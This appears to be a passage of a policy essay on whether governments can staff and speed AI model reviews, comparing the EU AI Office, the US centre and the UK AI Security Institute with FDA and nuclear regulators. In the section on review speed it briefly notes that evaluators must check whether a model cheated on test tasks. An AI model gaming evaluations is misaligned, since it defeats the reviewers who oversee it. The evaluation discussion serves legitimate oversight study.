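Hibbard cited the Manhattan Project as evidence that governments can find able reviewers, and he expected such people to "help more than hinder" the designers they inspected. But good people may refuse the job, there may be too few of them for the work, or they may not be free to give an honest verdict. These problems need separate solutions, because an office can have excellent reviewers but too few of them, or enough reviewers who are afraid to refuse anyone approval.

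The Manhattan Project is evidence that a government can recruit talented scientists, but the conditions were unusual. In 1943 no private company was offering physicists ten times the salary to work on nuclear fission, and many of the project's scientists went back to universities soon after the war. A closer precedent is the committee that the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project, set up in 1947 to judge the safety of proposed reactors. Edward Teller, one of the best-known physicists from Los Alamos, chaired it. Teller was the sort of reviewer Hibbard had in mind, but he and the other members did the job part-time, when there were only a few reactors to consider.

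### How many reviewers there are

Published staff figures for the EU's AI Office seem to conflict. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July 2026, days before the office gained its enforcement powers. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times count of about 40 in September. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

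The figures conflict mostly because they cover different units and dates. The safety unit has roughly 36 to 40 people. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two together had 71, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The 38 newcomers are probably the posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which invited applications for about 40 contract jobs spread over 2027 and shared between the two units. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget, and some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people at the end of 2027, many of whom will not be able to judge a technical argument.

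Virkkunen's total of more than 140 staff covers the whole office, for which the European Commission also lists units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good", so it doesn't show how many staff are reviewers. The office has still grown since December 2024, when *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put its staff at about 85, of whom only about 30 were working on the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

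Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since signed an open letter asking the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* traces the same number to a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which meant it only for supervising general-purpose models. In November Pour Demain and others wrote again, this time to the EU's heads of government. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs people who can verify them, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

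The American centre, CAISSI, is in a much weaker position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $300,000 in pay, benefits and computing, that budget would support 33 people. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of CAISSI's parent institute has been standing in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress started asking why.

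The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the largest of the three. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. DSIT, the science and technology department that runs the institute, says in its 2025–26 annual report that the technical staff has passed 100 and that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

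| Body | Staff | Money | Power to refuse a release beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | About 36 to 40 | €46.5 million for the whole office at the start | No |
| CAISSI | "Tiny" | $10 million a year | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in 2025; over 100 technical in 2026 | Roughly $80 million a year | No |
| FDA drug centre, for comparison | More than 5,000 before the cuts of 2025 | More than $2 billion a year for human drugs | Yes |

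The size comparison favors the FDA, because its staff also inspect factories, assess generic medicines and track side effects in thousands of products already on sale. A frontier AI regulator would oversee perhaps a dozen important companies. But the FDA's size shows how much work a government may take on once it insists on seeing the evidence and deciding for itself.

Designers seldom publish the size of their safety teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that departures had reduced the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI from about 30 to 16. That estimate is old, and it left out people working on security, misuse and ordinary product safety. It suggests that a government unit of 36 need not be much smaller than one company's specialist group, although the unit has to deal with all the companies.

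### The work that 36 people could do

A unit of 36 people, each working 1,600 hours a year, has 57,600 working hours a year. If a thorough review of one frontier model took 2,000 hours, the unit could complete 28 reviews a year if it did nothing else. The 2,000 hours is an illustration, since no government has yet required a full safety case for a frontier model and timed the review.

Reviewers also develop tests, investigate incidents, meet companies and brief ministers, so the table assumes that they spend half their time on reviews. It also assumes, generously, that everyone on the staff can do a review.

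| Staff | Reviews a year at 2,000 hours each | Reviews a year at 6,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 4 |
| 110 | 44 | 14 |
| 160 | 64 | 21 |

If ten designers each released four models a year that needed review, the regulator would have 40 reviews to do. That would be too many for 36 people, but 110 could just manage it if the designers' files were clear enough to read in 2,000 hours per model. At 6,000 hours, even the 160 people requested in the open letter would fall behind. The request is therefore fairly modest if the EU means to check each model properly, but more than it needs if the office will look closely only at the few that worry it. AI Founders expects the office to take the second approach for now, acting mainly on complaints.

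Turnover further reduces the number of reviews the staff can complete. If a new reviewer needs six months to become useful and leaves after two years, a quarter of the staff's time goes on learning the job, and the 28 reviews in the first calculation fall to 21. The EU's new contracts run for one year at first and six at most, so the office will have to keep replacing people even if none of them wants to leave.

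China offers a rough check on these figures. Its Cyberspace Administration reported clearing 238 generative AI services in 2024 but has not published how many people examine them. At 2,000 hours each, the reviews would have required about 300 full-time examiners. Provincial branches share the work, but the actual checks are probably still much shorter. Shorter checks are possible because the Chinese tests are narrow and have pass marks fixed in advance, which leaves examiners much less to judge.

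### Pay, passports and shares

The UK's AI Security Institute advertises salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists a base salary of £74,605 for the most senior grade plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395, so nearly half the pay comes from an exception to the usual scale. The EU has no such allowance. Transformer found AI Office jobs in 2025 paying the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. In the United States, the ordinary civil service scale stops at $197,200 in 2026.

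AI companies pay several times more than governments. Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading firms can easily get pay packages worth seven figures. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on catastrophic risks.

Governments could afford to match that salary, if not the shares. Paying 160 reviewers $555,000 each would cost $89 million a year, about 4% of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. The main obstacles are governments' own pay rules and the politics behind them. An American reviewer on $555,000 would earn more than the president, whose salary is $400,000, and few ministers would want to defend paying reviewers that much to nurses and soldiers.

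Besides money, hiring rules and delays are obstacles. Recruits to the AI Office must be EU citizens, be able to work in two EU languages, and sit a computer-based test. Transformer's interviewees also described an unwritten pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and said hiring took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By the end of July 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

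The British institute can consider applicants of any nationality, which widens the field a good deal. But the programme manager's job requires a security clearance, for which a candidate should normally have lived in the UK for five years. Some checking is hard to avoid, because reviewers see unreleased models and, sometimes, working instructions for breaking into other people's computers. If a government relaxes its vetting to hire faster, it may give a foreign intelligence service access that designers have spent years trying to prevent.

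Conflict-of-interest rules may exclude the people best qualified to review a frontier model. Many of the people who know most about these models hold stock in the companies that build them, and the rules generally bar officials from deciding matters that affect their own wealth. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for government might have to sell their shares, which can be hard while the company is private, or stay out of reviews of models from OpenAI and its rivals.

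A change of political mood could also end a reviewer's job, and specialists who give up a company salary for public service will want some assurance that the post will exist in a year. CAISI, which had two directors in 2026, is an extreme case, but large and established regulators are exposed too. In 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA employees. It said it would spare drug reviewers, though they depend on colleagues who manage files, meetings and computers.

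Governments can also lose staff to each other. At least two members of the EU's AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer. So few people both understand models and are willing to work for a government that the EU and Britain are competing for the same ones.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal condition of regulation, because the rules matter a great deal to the industry but little to any one member of the public. Capture can happen without bribes, since a reviewer who likes the designers and hopes to work for them one day may sincerely come to think their arguments are good enough.

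Reviewers who leave a regulator often go to work for the industry they reviewed. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 people who had assessed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. These moves don't show that the reviewers had been lenient, since people trained to assess drugs have few other employers to choose from.

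Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found better evidence of leniency among American patent examiners, whose decisions are easier to compare. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other applicants, and these extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Lawyers who went on to private firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their ability, although there were some signs of leniency among those in Washington.

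Which pattern AI reviewers follow may depend on why companies would later hire them. A company that needs someone to find flaws in its models has reason to hire the reviewer who found the most, but a company that needs approvals has reason to hire a reviewer who was lenient toward it. If governments gained the power to refuse a release, lenient reviewers would become more valuable hires, so leniency could become a bigger problem just as reviewers' decisions began to matter.

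There is little direct evidence that designers have captured an AI regulator, partly because the offices are so new and refuse so little. The clearest threat to independence so far comes from politicians. ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reports that officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more detailed account from The Information, a technology news site. According to that account, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

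Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are plausible, and CAISI certainly needs the money. But such an arrangement is much more worrying when the centre publishes nothing. If CAISI released its test results, outside researchers could compare them with their own and notice if they became suspiciously favourable. Without those results, outsiders could not tell a captured centre from an honest one.

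By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but its motive is unclear. A company trying to escape inspection would be unlikely to want a stronger inspector, but one that expects some inspection anyway might prefer a federal office it already knows to fifty state ones.

A regulator can also lean towards an industry because its own government has told it to promote that industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and keep it safe, and critics came to believe it was neglecting safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI Office has a similar arrangement, with its safety unit in the same directorate as units that support European AI, and CAISSI's full name begins with "Center for Advancing Innovation".

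### Making applicants pay

The best-documented remedy for a shortage of reviewers comes from American drug regulation. By the early 1990s, companies and patients were complaining about the FDA's delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, on condition that it spent the money on reviews and aimed to meet agreed deadlines. Companies accepted the fee, about $100,000 in the first year, because selling a successful drug a month earlier was worth far more.

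The FDA hired around 600 more staff in the law's first five years. According to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors, the typical time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The auditors also found that about 3.1% of new drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons in the eight years before the law and 3.5% in the eight years after it, a difference too small to show much about whether the law affected safety.

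The deadlines may also have led reviewers to rush. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems after approval than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis.

The more basic complaint is that the fees made the agency dependent on the companies. Fees now fund about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The law also expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the fees and the accompanying performance targets with the industry. Defenders reply that a company pays its fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so no single decision affects the budget. They could add that a tax-funded agency depends on Congress, which companies also lobby. The dependence is real, but it gives companies influence mainly through the renewal talks, where they can press for faster reviews, and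 much less over any one application.

The same method could easily pay for AI reviewers. At $300,000 a person, the 160 staff that the open letter proposed would cost $48 million. If ten designers split that equally, each would pay $4.8 million, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. The FDA charged almost as much, $4.7 million, for a single application with clinical data in its 2026 financial year.

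With only ten payers, though, each would supply a tenth of the regulator's income and could threaten to leave the market. A legislature could reduce that risk by fixing the levy in law, collecting it through the treasury, and guaranteeing the regulator's budget if a company left. The EU's Digital Services Act already charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Fees would solve the shortage of money, but the regulator could use them to raise salaries only if the law allowed it. If it were bound to the ordinary pay scale, it could fund more posts but would struggle to fill them.

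### Special pay, borrowed experts and a new agency

Legislatures have made exceptions to the pay scale. Roughly a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let it pay salaries comparable to those at the banking regulators, which paid more. Turnover fell, though the end of the technology boom had also made private jobs scarcer. In 2016 Congress let the FDA pay certain scientists up to the president's salary. The British technical allowance also raises specialists' pay, but more modestly. Other officials tend to resent special pay, but the record suggests that it helps even when it doesn't match a company's offer.

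Governments can also borrow staff through secondments, in which a university or company employee works for the government for a year or two and then returns to their employer. This brings in current knowledge quickly, which is useful in a field where experience soon becomes outdated. However, a secondee from an AI designer has much the same divided loyalty as the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Secondees from universities and non-profit groups mostly avoid this conflict, and a government could have company secondees build tests while keeping them out of decisions about their employer or its rivals.

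The EU has returned to something like Teller's committee, with a panel of 60 independent experts supporting the AI Office. The panel gives the office access to people who would never take a full-time job in Brussels. These part-time advisers might catch an error that 36 officials had missed, but they cannot read every file.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems, and companies that released one without taking part would face heavy daily fines. A dedicated agency could have its own pay scale and offer specialists a career among colleagues who understand their work. It could also have safety as its only task, a change Congress made for nuclear power regulation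 in 1974.

However, a new agency would not create new experts. It would start by hiring them away from CAISI, universities and groups like METR. It would not necessarily be harder for industry or a president to control, since lobbyists would have one target and a president could choose its leader. Congress tried to protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal without cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. An AI agency would also have to find its own staff, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited regulators from the Atomic Energy Commission. The closest equivalent for AI is the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute in London.

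### How far the British institute answers the objection

People who share Hibbard's optimism can point to the AI Security Institute, which built a team of over 100 technical people in about three years while offering a fraction of what companies pay. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the institute also lists Oxford among the places its senior staff came from. Yudkowsky's fear that officials would be unable to understand what the designers showed them is very hard to maintain about this group.

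Its advertisement suggests why some researchers would accept a large pay cut to work there. It offers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", and chances to publish. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that its founders had set it up to act like "great startups within government", free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

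Much of the AI Security Institute's attraction for staff, however, is that it is not a regulator. It calls itself a research organisation, and it can choose interesting questions, test the models it thinks matter, and leave the others alone. A reviewer with the power to refuse a release would have to take every application, meet deadlines, write reasons that could survive an appeal, and perhaps defend them in court. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, cited the institute's non-regulatory role in criticising Brussels. Uuk told Transformer that many of the British staff may work only on advanced models and "are not even part of a regulatory environment", and found it hard to understand why the AI Office was much less ambitious. Some of the British staff would probably leave if the job became mostly casework. Others might find it more worthwhile, because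 companies would have to act on their findings.

The institute's independence has not been tested under the strongest pressure either. It sees unreleased models because companies have agreed to show them, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Companies, however, have little reason to pressure a tester that cannot block a release. If the institute could do so, it would no longer need their goodwill, but they would have more reason to pressure it, since a single unfavourable decision could cost one of them billions.

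Britain's record on staff numbers is encouraging. At 1,600 hours a year each, 100 technical staff have time for 80 reviews of 2,000 hours, or 40 if they spend half their time on other work. Forty reviews would cover the ten hypothetical designers, each releasing four models a year. So a government that pays well above its usual scale, hires foreigners and lets its experts work without interference can assemble enough people to review frontier models about as fast as they are now released. The UK did it for roughly $80 million a year. The EU and the United States have so far chosen not to. The EU has the law but lacks the staff, while the United States has most of the designers, but its centre has $10 million and no permanent leader.

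## Whether review can move as fast as the designs change

On paper, the UK's AI Security Institute has enough technical staff to review about forty models a year. But that total doesn't show how long a designer waits for an answer, or whether the model is still the newest when the answer comes. Review may lag because the checking takes a long time, because files wait in a queue, or because the rules describe the systems of several years ago.

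### How far models move during one review

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes a widely used measure of AI progress based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do self-contained tasks, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. If a task takes a person *t* hours, that chance is roughly 1/(1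 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *h* is the time horizon in hours and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *b* equal to 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works alone. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

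If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/3.6</sup> during a review that lasts *T* months. The factor is about 1.2 for one month, the longest early access the US executive order allows. It is 6.9 for ten months, the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug once it has accepted the file. It is about 3,250 for the 42 months US officials allowed for one new reactor design.

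The model under review does not change in that time. The factor describes how far the newest models have moved beyond it, only on METR's kind of task, and doesn't measure danger. A model could gain hours on its time horizon by getting better at tidying databases, which is no use to an attacker, or it could become dangerous in one small step by learning the last skill it needs to complete a break-in alone. Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

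The measurements are also rough. In January one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

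The gap may be even wider in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation put the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

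The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But over 42 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1,560 if the doubling time were 10% longer and about 8,000 if it were 10% shorter.

The trend may also speed up or slow down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research. A shortage of chips or money could slow progress.

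The factor of 3,250 is too speculative to use as a forecast. Multiplying it by 27 hours gives 88,000 hours, or about 44 years of one person's full-time work, and it is unclear what completing such a task would mean. METR's author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because people do projects of that length together and METR's tasks involve no collaboration. The shorter reviews are easier to judge. If horizons doubled only every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend, the factors would be 1.1 for one month, 2.7 for ten and 64 for 42. At either rate, the reviewed model is still nearly the newest after one month and hardly used after 42, so the rate matters most for reviews of about ten months.

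### Three and a half years for a reactor

The best evidence on how long thorough reviews take comes from other industries. The review at the slow end of the range was for the American company NuScale's first small reactor, which can cool itself in an emergency without extra water, outside power or an operator.

NuScale's reactor design began at Oregon State University in 2000. The company spent over $500 million and two million working hours preparing its application, according to Modern Power Systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received the application on 6 January 2017 and accepted it for review on 23 March (NRC, *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*). The application was 12,000 pages long, and NuScale gave the NRC's auditors access to more than two million further pages, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor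 Design* (2020).

The NRC's staff spent 115,000 hours on the first phase alone. The 36 people in the EU's AI safety unit would need two years to work that many hours if they did nothing else. Across six design certifications, the NRC reports an average of 179,395 staff hours and a maximum of 257,104. At its 2024 rate of $317 an hour, an average review costs the applicant about $57 million. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) gives a consistent range of $50 million to $75 million in fees for large reactors. Developing and testing a design costs the designer several times more than the review.

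The staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned. Formal certification took until January 2023, six years after the application arrived. By then, McDermott (2023) reported, NuScale had already applied for approval of a larger version.

Much of the delay came from the designer. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that NuScale applied before finishing the design. It had not completed the required piping design or tested one of the valves in the emergency cooling system. When it ran the tests during the review, the results forced changes, and reviewers had to go back over work they had already done. The NRC also kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues". One was the kind of problem a review is supposed to find: emergency cooling might redistribute the boron that absorbs neutrons,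 which could let the chain reaction restart after the reactor had shut down.

NuScale was also slow to answer questions. The NRC had proposed 30 days for each reply. NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit about 70% of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues.

The NRC also blamed itself. It had divided the application among specialist branches, whose reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to safety. For example, the reactor needs no safety-grade electricity supply, so reviewers could not use their usual approach to the electric power chapter until colleagues had finished several others. Reviewers also sent formal written questions that an audit might have answered sooner. NuScale complained that the lack of an appeal process let the staff's demands grow from one applicant to the next, whether or not they improved safety. The NRC replied that applicants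 could already take disputes to its senior managers and that formal appeals would take more time.

The incentive Hibbard described did work here. In July 2012, more than four years before applying, NuScale sent the NRC an analysis of where its design departed from the usual ways of complying. The burden of proof made NuScale explain its design early and at great length, but it did not make the review quick.

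Reviews of nuclear reactor designs got faster with experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to spend 24 months reviewing NuScale's second design, a larger version of the first, but finished in 22, according to its *Licensing Efficiencies*. It approved the design in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, Utility Dive reported. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would still grow about 69-fold in 22 months and 32-fold in 18.

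AI reviewers have some advantages over nuclear ones. They can test a model without building anything and repeat the test the same afternoon. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but the equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated. A safety case would need many measurements besides the time horizon, and someone would have to judge whether they support the conclusion. AI designers also tend to keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and similar late changes were among the main reasons the NuScale review took so much work.

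### The queue

METR lacks the capacity to measure every important model. In May 2026 it had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An office that has to approve every release can't skip models as METR does, so any backlog delays releases.

The simplest model of a waiting line assumes that designs arrive at random, that review times vary at random, and that the office handles one design at a time. If the office can complete *m* reviews a year and *a* designs arrive, the average time from application to verdict is 1/(*m* − *a*) years. The table applies this to an office that can do 12 reviews a year, so each review takes a month on average once started.

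| Designs arriving each year | Average time from application to verdict |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months |
| 10 | 6 months |
| 11 | 1 year |
| 11.5 | 2 years |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit |

The office can review 12 designs a year and receives only 11, but a designer waits a year on average for one month's work. Reviewers cannot save free time from a quiet month for a busy one, and one long review delays every design behind it. A little spare capacity therefore makes a large difference. If the office could do 14 reviews a year and still received 11 designs, the average wait would fall from a year to four months.

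Near the limit of review capacity, the quality of the designers' files matters almost as much. Hibbard's incentive, the burden of proof, could lead designers to write clearer files or to send more evidence. With 11 arrivals a year, if clearer files make the average review 10% shorter, the time to a verdict falls from a year to about five months. If more evidence makes each review 5% longer, the time rises to 28 months.

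Real queues can be shorter or longer than this one. If every review took exactly a month, the average time from application to decision, with 11 applications a year, would be six and a half months. That is a good reason to fix the tests in advance, as China does. But companies often hurry to answer one another's releases, so their applications may arrive in clusters, which makes the wait longer.

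The leading companies release models too often for an office that does 12 reviews a year. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's list shows that OpenAI produced GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and May 2026. In the same period Anthropic produced Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and by June it had added Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google was slower, moving from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic were each producing a notable model at least every two months, so they alone could take up all 12 reviews.

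Many of these releases were modest updates. A regulator could review the first model of a family in full and then check only what had changed, much as the NRC's reviewers built on their knowledge of NuScale's first reactor. That would shorten the queue more than any likely increase in staff. But as the Boeing 737 MAX showed, this approach is safe only if the designer must disclose every change that could matter.

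### Rules that age

Hibbard based his 2003 threshold of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on expert opinion. He meant it to leave ordinary computing unregulated but exclude intelligence far beyond the human level. Nvidia's B200, a common AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second at the precision often used for training, so a single chip running any learning program would now fall under the rule.

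His limit for individual chips is even more outdated. Under the strict version of his plan, only inspected computing centres could buy chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold. He thought 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second would be plenty for pictures and sound at home. A PlayStation 5 does about ten times that. His rule allowed exemptions for harmless learning programs after an inspection, but inspectors would now have to deal with many millions of machines.

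The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations measures the total computation used to train a model. One B200 chip at full speed would need about 140 years to reach it. Ten thousand of them, working at a realistic 40% of full speed, would take about 13 days. As chips improve, more companies can afford to train models above the threshold, so the rule extends from the handful of most capable models to many ordinary ones.

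The threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Its designers had trained it to reason at length before answering, so part of its ability came from computing done after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have escaped the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California was then considering. They also ask whether regulators should count the computing used when a designer has one model write training data for another, restarts a failed run, or lets a model keep learning while customers use it. The answer changes the total, and a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer a lower one.

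European legislators foresaw some of this, so the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and apply the rules to a model below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. Both arrangements are more flexible than the American ozone statute. Officials still have to notice that the number is wrong and agree on a better one, and nobody has yet found a measure that tracks danger more closely and is as easy to apply.

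The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses before they took effect, moving the deadlines from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these by April 2025, but the standards were not ready. Several countries had also been slow to appoint authorities to apply the rules. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the Commission presented it as part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork.

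The postponement spared companies from meeting requirements that nobody had yet specified. It also showed that a law that leaves its details to committees can be implemented only as fast as the committees write them.

### Following the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The law could apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount, which in 2025 would have covered five to ten American firms. The regulator would then examine how each firm tests its models, protects its secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff. A new release would not require a new review, so most of the queue would disappear. The law would also cover a small but capable model like o1-mini, because it covers the company that made it.

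California already bases part of its oversight on the company, since its heavier duties fall only on designers with high revenue. But a spending threshold can become outdated too. If good models become cheap to build, a small company might make a dangerous one and fall outside the law. A well-run company can also make an unsafe model, so overseeing companies can replace most routine reviews of models, but not the examination of a model with a new and dangerous ability.

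In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the data and AI company Databricks, argues for watching what systems do after release. He points out that no reviewer can test a model with tools that do not exist yet. Society doesn't lock people up for being capable of crime, and Stoica would likewise hold AI systems accountable for what they do, under continuous and independent assessment.

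Continuous assessment removes the worst effect of slow review, which is that reviewers approve a model once and then stop checking it. The comparison with regulating people is weaker. Stoica names driving and medicine as activities that society regulates well, but surgeons need a licence before their first operation, and Stoica does keep testing before release as a "baseline". Punishment after the fact also works because one criminal can usually do only limited damage. Supervisors can find fraud or bad advice and make the company fix it, but if a model helped somebody start an epidemic, they would find out too late.

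The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States, an approach between a single review and distant monitoring. The inspectors have offices on the site, can go where they like, and stay no more than seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Hibbard proposed a similar arrangement, with inspectors placed inside licensed design teams.

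Inspectors at an AI company would learn about a model while its designers were still building it. They could ask about a strange test result the same day, without waiting 60 days for a reply. They would have done most of the reading before the application arrived, and a late change like the one that disrupted the NuScale review would not surprise them. Placing two inspectors at each of ten companies would take only 20 people, though they would need to be very good. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, since they check that a plant operates as its licence requires, while AI inspectors would be judging a design that was still changing. AI inspectors would also work every day with the people who made the design, which would put them at greater risk of capture than reviewers in a distant office, so someone else should probably make the final decision.

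Legislators can also write rules that set a goal and leave the method to the designer. British law has required employers since 1974 to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and that wording still applies after several generations of machinery. A rule that a model must not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon would not need rewriting when training methods changed. But reviewers would have to decide in each case whether the designer had met the goal, which takes more time and skill than checking a number.

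### Making the designers wait

All these remedies try to help regulators catch up. Supporters of prior approval say it shifts the burden of keeping pace to the designer. A company that builds models faster than anyone can check them only lengthens its own wait, so it has reasons to release fewer models, finish them before applying, and pay for more reviewers. American drug companies accepted fees in 1992 for this reason. Without prior approval, a slow review doesn't delay the release, and the public uses the model before the review is finished.

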